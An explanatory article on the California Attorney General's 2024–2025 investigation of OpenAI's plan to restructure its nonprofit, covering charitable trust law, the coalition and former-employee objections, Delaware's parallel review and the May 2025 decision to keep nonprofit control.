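# The California Attorney General's review of OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

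## The Attorney General's power over charities and the first questions to OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and in 2024 its leaders planned to end the charity's control of the business. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, and his office investigated whether assets pledged to the public would instead benefit private investors. The review ended on October 27, 2025, when the Attorney General and OpenAI signed a memorandum under which he "shall not object" to a revised plan that keeps the charity in control (California Attorney General, 2025).

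### From a charity to the December 2024 plan

OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set up OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) as a Delaware corporation in December 2015. Its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of artificial intelligence for the public's benefit. Under another clause, which later became central to the inquiry, the nonprofit's property "is irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders quoted this clause in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) (the petition), which it sent to Bonta in April 2025. The nonprofit registered to do business in California in January 2016 and entered the Attorney General's registry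 of charities in 2017. In 2020 it changed its stated purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity".

OpenAI's research cost more than donors were giving. In March 2019 its leaders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and, according to the petitioners, moved the staff, work product and computing resources into it. They called it a capped-profit company because investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit kept control of the company through a management company it wholly owned.

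After 2019, the nonprofit owned little that would appear on an ordinary balance sheet. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, found about $18.5 million of reported assets. The nonprofit's main assets were its control of the business and its claim on profits above the cap, and it was a long way from collecting on that claim. Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The petitioners, relying on press accounts of partly secret contracts, put Microsoft's share at 75 percent of profits until it recovered that sum and 49 percent afterwards, up to a limit of apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit's share in the meantime was 2 percent.

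On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, those of affected people and a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". That wording suggests that control would move to the for-profit, though reporters at the California news outlet CalMatters thought the announcement stopped short of that. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged both of its valuable rights for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisors, and would have hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

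### The money behind the plan

OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and it needed money from investors who would not accept a cap on their profits. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion. The petitioners quoted a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business or the funding would convert into debt, which the loss-making company would then owe its investors. On September 30, just before the round closed, Public Citizen (2024) had pointed Bonta to a Reuters report that the investment also depended on removing the profit cap.

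In March 2025, after Bonta's office had begun asking questions, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a larger funding round of $40 billion with similar conditions. NBC DFW reported a valuation of $300 billion. Half of the money depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fortune gave the deadline as the end of 2025.

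These dates strengthened the Attorney General's position, because a lawsuit that only delayed the restructuring could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. A regulator who can only ask questions and threaten to sue has modest power over a company with time to spare.

### Charitable trust and the Supervision Act

In a private trust, someone holds property for named people, who can go to court if the trustee misuses it. A charity's beneficiaries are the public at large rather than named people, so the law gives a public official the job of suing on their behalf. Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, wrote that the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who in this case are "all of humanity".

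Such an official enforces a duty called a charitable trust, which requires a charity to use its assets only for its stated purposes. In California, this duty arises even if no donor wrote it down. Public Citizen cited a 1953 decision, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, in which the California Supreme Court treated everything a charitable corporation owns as held in trust for its declared purpose, as if a donor had made that a condition of the gift. A charity may still sell its property or reorganize, but it must keep using the value for the same purpose, which is why so much of the argument over OpenAI was about price.

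The Attorney General's powers come mainly from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, or Supervision Act. Incorporation in Delaware does not exempt OpenAI. Section 12582.1 of the California Government Code defines a charitable corporation to include "any similar foreign corporation doing business or holding property in this State", and "foreign" here includes corporations from other American states. The *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* extends oversight to other organizations that hold charitable assets, which is relevant because most of what OpenAI had built was in the for-profit.

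Under section 12588 the Attorney General may investigate a charity's "transactions and relationships" to find out whether it is carrying out its purposes as its articles of incorporation require. He may order any agent, trustee, corporation or other person to appear, give information under oath and produce books, papers and evidence of assets and debts. Section 12598 gives him primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. It also lets him recover legal and expert costs from defendants he sues, and suspend or revoke the registration of a charity that breaks the Act.

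The Attorney General can go to court to secure compliance under section 12591, and no court may modify or end a charitable trust unless he is a party to the case. Section 12596 allows him ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. If OpenAI had restructured over his objection, the company and anyone who bought its shares would have faced the risk of such a suit for a decade.

### Objecting and approving

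Press reports, including Fortune's, often misstated the law, or at least greatly oversimplified it, by saying that OpenAI needed Bonta's approval. The claim was a fair description of his leverage.

California does have an approval process for hospitals and similar facilities. Under section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a health facility must get the Attorney General's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control over them, to a for-profit. He must hold at least one public meeting in the county concerned and decide within 90 days, which he can extend by 45. He may consider whether the price is fair market value, whether private parties gain, whether the proceeds stay within the charitable trust and whether the deal is in the public interest. The legislature enacted this law in 1996. That decade, Blue Cross of California,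 a nonprofit health insurer, moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and the state required it to give $3.2 billion to health foundations. Public Citizen and the petitioners both cited the health conversions of those years as the model for OpenAI.

Under section 5913, other charities need only give the Attorney General 20 days' written notice before disposing of "all or substantially all" of their assets outside the usual course of their activities. The California Code of Regulations sets the threshold at 75 percent of the charity's assets, by book value or market value, and counts a series of related deals as one, so a charity cannot avoid the rule by splitting up a sale. The notice must contain all material facts, including any opposition the charity expects. A charity needs the Attorney General's consent only for particular acts, such as a loan to a director or, as the Urban Institute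 notes in its survey of state charity rules, a merger with an organization that is not a charity. The December 2024 plan, as OpenAI announced it, involved neither.

The notice rule may not have bound OpenAI. Section 5914 expressly mentions nonprofits from other states, while section 5913 refers only to "a corporation". Whether California or Delaware law governed the nonprofit became a point of dispute in 2025. OpenAI did give notice of its final deal, on October 10 and 13, 2025, but the memorandum does not cite the provision it used.

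Bonta could therefore investigate, object and sue, and a judge would have made the final decision. If OpenAI had been a hospital, the statutes would also have required him to hold a public meeting and decide by a fixed date, but they required neither for OpenAI. He could conduct the whole review in private.

### The letter of December 6, 2024

Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, sent OpenAI the first known set of written questions on December 6, 2024. He worked in the Charitable Trusts Section, the part of the California Department of Justice that supervises charities and their assets. OpenAI did not announce its plan until three weeks later, so he was relying on press reports and whatever the company had told his office privately. Reuters had reported in September that control of the business would move to a public benefit corporation, and Bloomberg had reported in November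 that OpenAI and the Attorney General were in talks.

CalMatters brought the letter to wider notice with a story that The Markup also ran on January 23, 2025, as *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Lamerdin cited his office's "responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust" and clauses in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation under which its assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Those clauses were a natural choice because section 12588 allows the Attorney General to test a charity's conduct against its articles. The clauses also contained a promise OpenAI had made in 2015, before it had investors.

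The Attorney General asked OpenAI how it intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what its restructuring plan was and what its assets were worth. He wanted a response by January 8, 2025, about a month later. Nothing in the CalMatters account suggests that he used his power to compel testimony under oath at this stage.

The question about value was probably the hardest to answer. The nonprofit had little cash or equipment, so the main task was to value its control of the for-profit and its claim to profits above the cap. In its September letter, Public Citizen reasoned that buyers of ordinary companies pay 20 to 30 percent of a company's total value for control. OpenAI's new funding round reportedly valued the business at $150 billion, which would put control at $30 billion or more. Public Citizen considered $30 billion a minimum, because a buyer would also gain the freedom to run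 the business for profit, and the nonprofit deserved separate payment for giving up the cap. The estimate is crude, and control may be worth less to a buyer who is legally bound to keep the charitable mission. Still, it shows that far more was at stake than the $18.5 million in the nonprofit's accounts.

Whether OpenAI met the January deadline is unknown. A spokesperson for Bonta declined to tell CalMatters, citing the need to protect an ongoing investigation, and OpenAI would not answer questions about the letter on the record. By April the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, according to *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, a news story carried by Value The Markets. The two sides were talking, however. In a letter to Bonta of May 15, 2025, OpenAI (2025) referred to matters it had "discussed in detail with your office".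 In the final memorandum, Bonta relied on documents and information that OpenAI had supplied during the review, but did not reproduce any of them. The state's regulations place a charity's formal notices in a public file, with exceptions for material such as trade secrets, but make no such provision for answers to an investigator's questions.

### When the inquiry began

In his *Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, released on October 28, 2025, Bonta said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half". That would put the start around April 2024, about eight months before Lamerdin's letter, but Bonta gave no starting date. Most of the evidence for the early months comes from people who were writing to him. Delaware's attorney general says her own review began on October 9, 2024.

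Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, sent Bonta his first letter on January 9, 2024. Two months earlier, the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive. Pressure from investors and staff brought him back within days, and directors who had reportedly voted against him then left. Weissman argued that the for-profit now controlled the nonprofit, when the law required the reverse. He asked Bonta to investigate and, if he found this to be true, to seek to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to another charity.

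That letter went to the office's general inquiry unit. When Public Citizen (2024) wrote again on March 5, Weissman addressed Lamerdin by name at the Charitable Trusts Section, nine months before Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI. The office seems to have assigned the matter to a particular lawyer by then, which would fit Bonta's dating quite well, but this is thin evidence for a formal investigation. Weissman's *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, again addressed to both men, still urged them to investigate and to "commence an inquiry" into the nonprofit's value, so he had apparently not heard of any investigation.

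Bonta described an investigation of OpenAI's "initial plan to restructure" and then of the revised one, but no such plan was public in April 2024. His office may have started with Weissman's questions about who controlled whom and taken up the restructuring when it surfaced. Alternatively, OpenAI may have told the office of its intentions early, or Bonta may have rounded up to "a year and a half". The first explanation fits the letters best, but it is a guess.

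Outsiders were no better informed at the end of the year. On December 12, Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, wrote to Bonta asking him to stop the conversion. On December 17, eleven days after Lamerdin's questions went out, Weissman's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general to "engage immediately" with the company.

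## The coalition petition of April 2025 and OpenAI's reply

On April 9, 2025, more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups asked Bonta to take OpenAI to court. The signers of the *Petition for Attorney General Action* included San Francisco Foundation head Fred Blackwell, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, the presidents of the California Endowment and the James Irvine Foundation, and labor leaders from the Teamsters and the food workers' union. They knew that Bonta's office was already investigating and wanted the investigation to include forensic accounting. They also wanted a lawsuit to halt the restructuring until OpenAI had accounted for everything the nonprofit had received or developed. The nonprofit's assets, at their full value, would then go to charities independent of OpenAI.

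Blackwell said the coalition did not oppose every conversion of a nonprofit into a business, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025). It wanted a proper accounting and an independent charity at the end. The legislature was no longer a likely alternative because AB 501, which would have blocked the conversion, had become a bill about aircraft liens.

OpenAI's lawyers replied on May 15 with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Ten days earlier, the company had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, so the lawyers answered an attack on the December 2024 plan by describing the May 2025 plan. They wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who obtained the letter, objected in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) that the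 petitioners had accurately described the plan as the public understood it in April. He was right, and this affects how much weight each of OpenAI's replies deserves.

### Which state's law applies

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts usually apply the law of the state where a corporation is incorporated to its internal affairs, such as how its board meets and adopts bylaws, so that two states do not impose conflicting rules on one company. Because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, OpenAI could have argued that Delaware law decided most of the dispute.

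The petitioners relied on an exception to the internal affairs doctrine in *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California appeals court decision. The doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governs the nonprofit's meetings and bylaws, but argued that California law governs the charitable trust because the nonprofit had always been headquartered in California and had built up its assets there.

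OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, writing in a footnote that such questions were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with the attorneys general of both states. They conceded nothing, so under either plan they could have raised the doctrine in court if Bonta had sued. The Supervision Act let Bonta investigate in any case, so the only open question was whether a judge would apply California's or Delaware's rules to the directors' conduct.

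### Did OpenAI divert charitable assets?

By 2019 the nonprofit had received substantial donations, including almost $50 million in 2018. Its staff had produced OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit for training AI by trial and error, and GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The petitioners argued that a charitable trust covered all of this when OpenAI's leaders moved it into the for-profit. They conceded that the transfer was not clearly unlawful, because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. But they thought OpenAI should have notified the Attorney General under section 5913, and they asked Bonta to find out whether the board had negotiated the terms at arm's length.

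OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had received fair market value in the form of a capped stake in the new company, in addition to its claim to profits above the caps. The board had commissioned an independent valuation to support the exchange. OpenAI's lawyers did not give the amount or name the valuer, so outsiders cannot check the valuation. They also wrote that OpenAI had reported the change to the Attorney General's office, citing a registration renewal of November 30, 2020, about 20 months after the transfer. Section 5913, if it applied, required advance notice.

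Fair value is a serious defense, and OpenAI could have used it under either plan. Its lawyers also described the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally" its equity interests, which nobody had diverted. That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to run the business. The omission matters little under the May plan, in which the nonprofit keeps that power, but it would have weakened OpenAI's defense under the December plan, in which the nonprofit would have given up what was perhaps its most valuable asset.

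The petitioners argued that Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 proved that the board could no longer protect those assets. They wrote that he had misled directors about safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund with $175 million in commitments. They attributed his return to employees and investors with money at stake. The petitioners relied on press reports and did not always use them carefully. They claimed that directors learned of GPT-2's full release from Twitter, but the article they cited is about ChatGPT's launch.

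OpenAI replied that virtually all employees had supported Altman and that there was "zero support" for the claim that money had motivated them. A former employee who had signed the staff letter backing Altman disputed this, telling Lovely that a sale of employees' shares was in progress and that people had millions of dollars at stake. This account comes from a single anonymous source, though one who admits to having had a financial motive. OpenAI also listed changes it had made since 2023, including five new independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

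These changes may have improved the board, but they do not settle whether any board could dismiss a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep. This is a problem for the May plan too, because its central safeguard is the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors.

### The open-source clause

The nonprofit's original certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning to publish it for others to use and modify. In 2020, soon after the partnership with Microsoft began, OpenAI replaced this with a promise to "seek to distribute" the technology. The petitioners called the change an illegal diversion, because donors had given money and researchers had built products with the technology under the earlier wording.

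The coalition relied on two California cases. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the state Supreme Court held that a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, even if another charitable use would benefit the public. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), an appeals court applied this rule strictly. It held that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics, and added that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use".

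Under *Queen of Angels*, a good reason for a new purpose does not release assets given for the old one. OpenAI therefore could not have defended itself with the safety arguments against publishing powerful models, though these are respectable, as the petitioners acknowledged. The wording of the old clause is a bigger difficulty for the petitioners. "Seek to" and "when applicable" left the board a lot of discretion, and open-sourcing reads more like a preferred method of distribution than a purpose. The move from a hospital to clinics in *Queen of Angels* seems a plainer change. The open-sourcing claim was arguable, but probably weaker than the one about control.

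OpenAI's lawyers did not answer this argument or discuss the clause or the two cases. They said the founders' mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but that wording was added to the certificate only in 2020. They did argue that other precedents differed from this case, pointing out that one concerned telemarketers who raised donations under false pretenses. But the petitioners had cited that case for the general rule that a charity holds its assets in trust, and the rule does not depend on the telemarketing.

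### Private benefit and the tax exemption

Federal law exempts a charity from income tax only if it operates exclusively for charitable purposes and its earnings do not enrich private parties. The petitioners argued that OpenAI met neither condition, since investors were entitled to profits before the nonprofit. They compared it with the nonprofit in *Est of Hawaii* (1979), which the US Tax Court found to be an instrument for subsidizing related for-profit companies. They also warned that other startups might begin as charities for the tax benefits and become for-profit once there was money to be made. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta had given Bonta much the same warning in December 2024.

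OpenAI replied that a charity may pursue its mission through a business it controls, even if investors and employees profit. It cited the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison shows that the basic arrangement is lawful, but it does not answer the complaint about how OpenAI divided its profits. OpenAI's lawyers said Google and Yahoo had partnered with Mozilla's subsidiary, but did not describe either as having a share of profits comparable to Microsoft's. The example also assumes that the charity keeps control, so it supports the 2019 structure and the May plan but would have done little to defend the December plan.

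OpenAI gave a better answer in another footnote. It pointed out that Bonta's office, when refusing a request from Musk in April, had written that the Internal Revenue Service should determine such matters. That answer works under either plan, but it leaves the complaint for the IRS to resolve.

### The health-care precedent

The petitioners wanted Bonta to follow the precedent of the health-care conversions of the 1990s, which had funded independent foundations. OpenAI objected that the nonprofit was not converting, and that the earlier actions were based on section 5914, which covers health facilities.

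The statutory objection is valid under both plans, but it does not fully rebut the precedent. Blue Cross of California, perhaps the key example in Public Citizen's view, was an insurer, and OpenAI's lawyers did not say how a law about health facilities explained that case. In any event, the petitioners' main argument rested on charitable trust law, which covers every charity.

OpenAI's claim of "no conversion" would have been literally true even under the December plan, because the nonprofit would have survived as a charity with shares. But Blue Cross had also moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and the state still required payment. The reply is persuasive only if the charity keeps control of the business, as it does in the May plan.

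OpenAI offered a richer nonprofit under its existing board instead of independent foundations. A new commission would advise on the nonprofit's charitable work, but it could not provide the independence from OpenAI that the coalition had asked for. Its members included Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, whose current president had signed the petition. The commission asked every petitioner for ideas. Company representatives also emailed coalition members about a partnership built on trust, while the lawyers linked the petitioners' arguments to Musk and other competitors in their letter. Aguilar complained to Lovely that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

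### What a public benefit corporation must do

The petitioners thought the name "public benefit corporation" suggested much stronger obligations than the law imposes, and concluded that the form allows a company to serve the public but does not compel it to. Under Delaware law, directors must balance the public benefit against other interests, but they owe the public no duty in doing so. Only shareholders with a substantial stake, not an attorney general, can sue to enforce the balance.

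OpenAI did not dispute this reading of the statute. It replied that the nonprofit would supervise the directors. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint them, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. This reply depends entirely on the May plan. To defend the December plan, OpenAI could have said at most that the nonprofit would own enough shares to sue, which is a much weaker protection than the power to dismiss the board.

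Lovely pointed out that even the May plan lowers the standard. The old company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. PBC directors have to weigh the two, and the nonprofit's power to dismiss them does not change what the law requires of them while they serve. He added that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. The nonprofit would therefore have to enforce it itself, so the doubts about its board after 2023 matter here too.

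### The price of control

A shareholder with a tenth of a company gets a tenth of whatever it pays out, but whoever controls the company decides whether it pays anything out, who runs it and what it sells. Buyers therefore pay extra, called a control premium, for a controlling stake. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was unusually costly to investors. OpenAI reminded Bonta that it had warned them that the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

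Weissman had calculated for Public Citizen a minimum of $30 billion for control alone, on top of any shares, based on a premium of 20 to 30 percent. He also thought money was not enough. He proposed that OpenAI pay for an expert board to judge when the company had developed AGI, and that OpenAI then license the technology for free to California and the federal government.

The petitioners asked Bonta to accept no valuation below $97.4 billion, the amount a group of investors led by Musk had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. Altman had rejected that offer at once. Unlike Weissman's estimate, the bid covered everything the nonprofit owned, including its claim on profits. One can compare the two by also applying Weissman's percentages to the $300 billion valuation of March 2025.

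| Value of the business | Control premium (20–30%) | Remainder of the $97.4 billion for all other rights |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $30–45 billion | $52.4–67.4 billion |
| $300 billion | $60–90 billion | $7.4–37.4 billion |

At the higher valuation, the bid looks low. A 30 percent premium would leave only $7.4 billion for the nonprofit's economic interests, or about 2.5 percent of the business. But the premium percentages come from ordinary takeovers, and nobody knows how well they fit a company like OpenAI. The investors behind these valuations also expected the profit cap to disappear, so the valuations probably included some value that still belonged to the nonprofit.

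OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" by a financially motivated competitor, meant to disrupt its fundraising. The objection has some merit, since Musk owned a rival company, xAI, and his lawyers had said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. A rival may also pay more than an asset is worth to anyone else, which makes its bid a poor measure of a minimum price. But a hostile bidder can still have the money to pay. The objection to Musk's motives would have applied equally to the December plan, and it does not provide a better estimate of the minimum price.

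OpenAI also replied that control would not change hands, so it did not need to be valued. This argument applies only to the May plan, and even there it answers only part of the dispute, because the nonprofit would still exchange its claim to all profits above the caps for a number of ordinary shares in the PBC that had yet to be decided. The lawyers promised a "substantial equity stake" without giving a percentage, and the parties did not settle its size until the autumn.

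### Musk's request to sue for the state

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former director of the nonprofit, had meanwhile applied for relator status in connection with Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI. California's Attorney General can grant this status to a private person, allowing them to bring a case in the state's name.

Musk needed relator status because he had no standing of his own to recover assets for the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims to recover them on that ground, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in a later filing. In March 2025 she had also refused to halt the restructuring. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). As a relator, Musk would have been enforcing the public's rights, so he would not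 have needed to show that his own gifts created a trust.

Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, refused the application on April 14, five days after the coalition sent its petition. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she wrote that Musk's request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians and that he and Zilis had not explained how the action would affect "wealthy tech executives" other than themselves. Noble also thought Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. OpenAI submitted the decision to the federal court the next day.

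If Musk's bid was a sham, as OpenAI said, he did not really want the assets, which weakens one of Noble's grounds for refusing him. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Reuters) that Musk's lawyer made a similar argument, saying Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. Noble could probably have refused him anyway under the general rule against interested relators, because Musk ran a competitor that stood to gain from any delay.

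Noble objected to Musk representing the public, so the refusal gave OpenAI no assurance about the restructuring itself. The office kept its own review open and could still choose whether to sue. When Musk asked the office to reconsider, Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", MLex reported in June (*Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025). Musk continued with the claims he could bring in his own name, and a jury rejected them in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

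## The former employees' letters, Delaware's review and the decision to keep nonprofit control

On April 17, 2025, eight days after the coalition sent its petition, another group of critics sent an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware. Ten of the signers had worked at OpenAI. The others included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the Harvard law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig. The petitioners had asked what the nonprofit's assets were worth and who should hold them. Not for Private Gain focused mainly on one asset, control of the business, and opposed selling it at any price.

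### Control as a safeguard

The signers started from the nonprofit's stated purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI was only one way to pursue it, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in 2019. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Shareholders would probably resist keeping that promise, so it is much more credible if a charity controls the company.

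The signers listed six safeguards, including the Charter's promise. Under the 2019 structure, the mission came before profit, the directors had a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce, and investors' profits were capped. OpenAI had also committed itself to a board with an independent majority, and any AGI it built would belong to the nonprofit. Altman had described most of these arrangements to the US Senate in May 2023 as a way of keeping OpenAI focused on its mission, and the signers wanted to know what had changed by September 2024. In their view, the December 2024 plan would eliminate the mission's priority over profit and the directors' enforceable duty. OpenAI had said little about the other four safeguards.

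Bonta and Jennings had a stake in whether the nonprofit kept control, because they supervise charities and have no comparable authority over PBCs. If the nonprofit gave up control, they could still check how it spent its money but would lose their influence over how the company developed and released AI.

The signers argued that no sale price could make up for this, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI anywhere else. OpenAI instead proposed that the nonprofit work on health care, education and science. The signers compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. They also cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision under which the people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty" to advance that purpose. A deal that clearly threatens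 the purpose is beyond the corporation's powers, even if directors with no personal interest approve it.

OpenAI's best counterargument was that control of a company does little for the mission if the company falls behind. It had told the court in Musk's lawsuit that its structure made it hard to attract investors and staff, since its main competitors all offered ordinary shares. The Charter also supports this argument, because it states that safety advocacy is not enough and that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. The signers replied that the structure was supposed to bring competitive disadvantages. They added that an OpenAI victory would help humanity only if OpenAI were better than its rivals, and that the nonprofit was the biggest difference between them. This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI ought to win the race, but it does not really address the possibility that the nonprofit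 would fully control a company that no longer matters.

They had a narrower argument that was harder to answer. Investors had asked OpenAI to simplify its capital structure, and OpenAI had specifically mentioned investors' unfamiliarity with the profit caps, but it had never explained why this required the nonprofit to give up control. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced a plan that removed the caps but left the nonprofit in control.

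The petition had called on Bonta to have the assets moved to independent charities. Not for Private Gain proposed keeping the existing nonprofit in charge under a stronger board, most of whose members would have no personal interest in the for-profit. The board would have its own staff and budget, and any director found to have undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision would have to leave. An independent foundation with a large endowment would have no power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. The existing nonprofit would keep that power but might never be willing to use it. In principle, an independent charity could have taken over the controlling stake, but neither attorney general required that.

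### The former employees go to court

Five of the ten former employees had already joined an attempt to support Musk in court. They were among twelve former employees, represented by Lessig, who asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers on April 11 to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

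The former employees wrote that OpenAI's executives had repeatedly told staff how important the nonprofit's oversight was, and that this oversight had helped the company recruit. Many people had joined because of the mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). If so, OpenAI had used its charitable structure to attract skilled staff as well as donations. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's complaint that the structure made hiring difficult, though both could be true of different years or recruits.

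Todor Markov, a former researcher, went further in a personal declaration. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff and accused Altman of lying to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution in reading his account. But he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

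OpenAI did not comment on the accusations against Altman. It said the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the signers worked, was itself a public benefit corporation. But Anthropic did not begin as a charity, so it had no nonprofit control to give up.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. This kind of evidence was more useful to the two attorneys general, who were investigating the facts.

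### Delaware's review

Jennings had her own authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and Delaware law defines its directors' duties. This made the two officials more effective together than either would have been alone. OpenAI could have argued in court that Bonta was applying the wrong state's law to its directors, but not that Jennings was.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on January 2 that she had disclosed the review in her own brief in the Musk case. Jennings hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal.

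The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the three things she wanted to ensure:

- **Purpose:** the public safety mission had to come first, undiluted by the PBC's financial interests.
- **Control:** the nonprofit had to keep control of the PBC.
- **Fair treatment:** the nonprofit had to get a fair deal, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

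Not for Private Gain was also mainly concerned with purpose and control, and the financial half of Jennings's third test covered the petitioners' question about price. Jennings added access to technology, which matters for a charity whose purpose concerns AGI because money alone would not let it work with the most advanced models. She did not make the board's independence from the company a separate test, although it was central to the petitioners' case.

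The two offices coordinated their reviews, met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and wrote to the company together in September 2025. Bonta signed his memorandum on October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents contain nearly identical clauses on how the PBC's directors must decide safety questions, which suggests that the offices negotiated much of the wording jointly.

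A Statement of No Objection is weaker than an approval. Jennings agreed not to oppose the deal in return for commitments that match her three tests. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. The nonprofit alone appoints those directors, and it gets access to the PBC's research, models and employees. Her announcement includes none of Moelis's figures, so outsiders cannot see how she decided that the nonprofit's financial terms were fair.

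### The announcement of May 5, 2025

By then OpenAI had long since abandoned the plan that prompted both reviews. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, published on May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The for-profit would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. The announcement did not explain how the control would work, but Storyboard18 reported in *OpenAI nonprofit keeps control as Sam Altman backs off restructuring plan* that the nonprofit's board would select the PBC's directors.

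| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the PBC's directors | Its shareholders, the nonprofit being one of them | The nonprofit |
| What the nonprofit owns | Shares in the PBC, at a value set with independent financial advisors | Shares in the PBC, in an amount supported by independent financial advisors, plus control |
| Profit caps | Not mentioned, but investors reportedly wanted them gone | Removed |
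| Directors' duty under Delaware's default rules | Balance profit and public benefit | Balance profit and public benefit |

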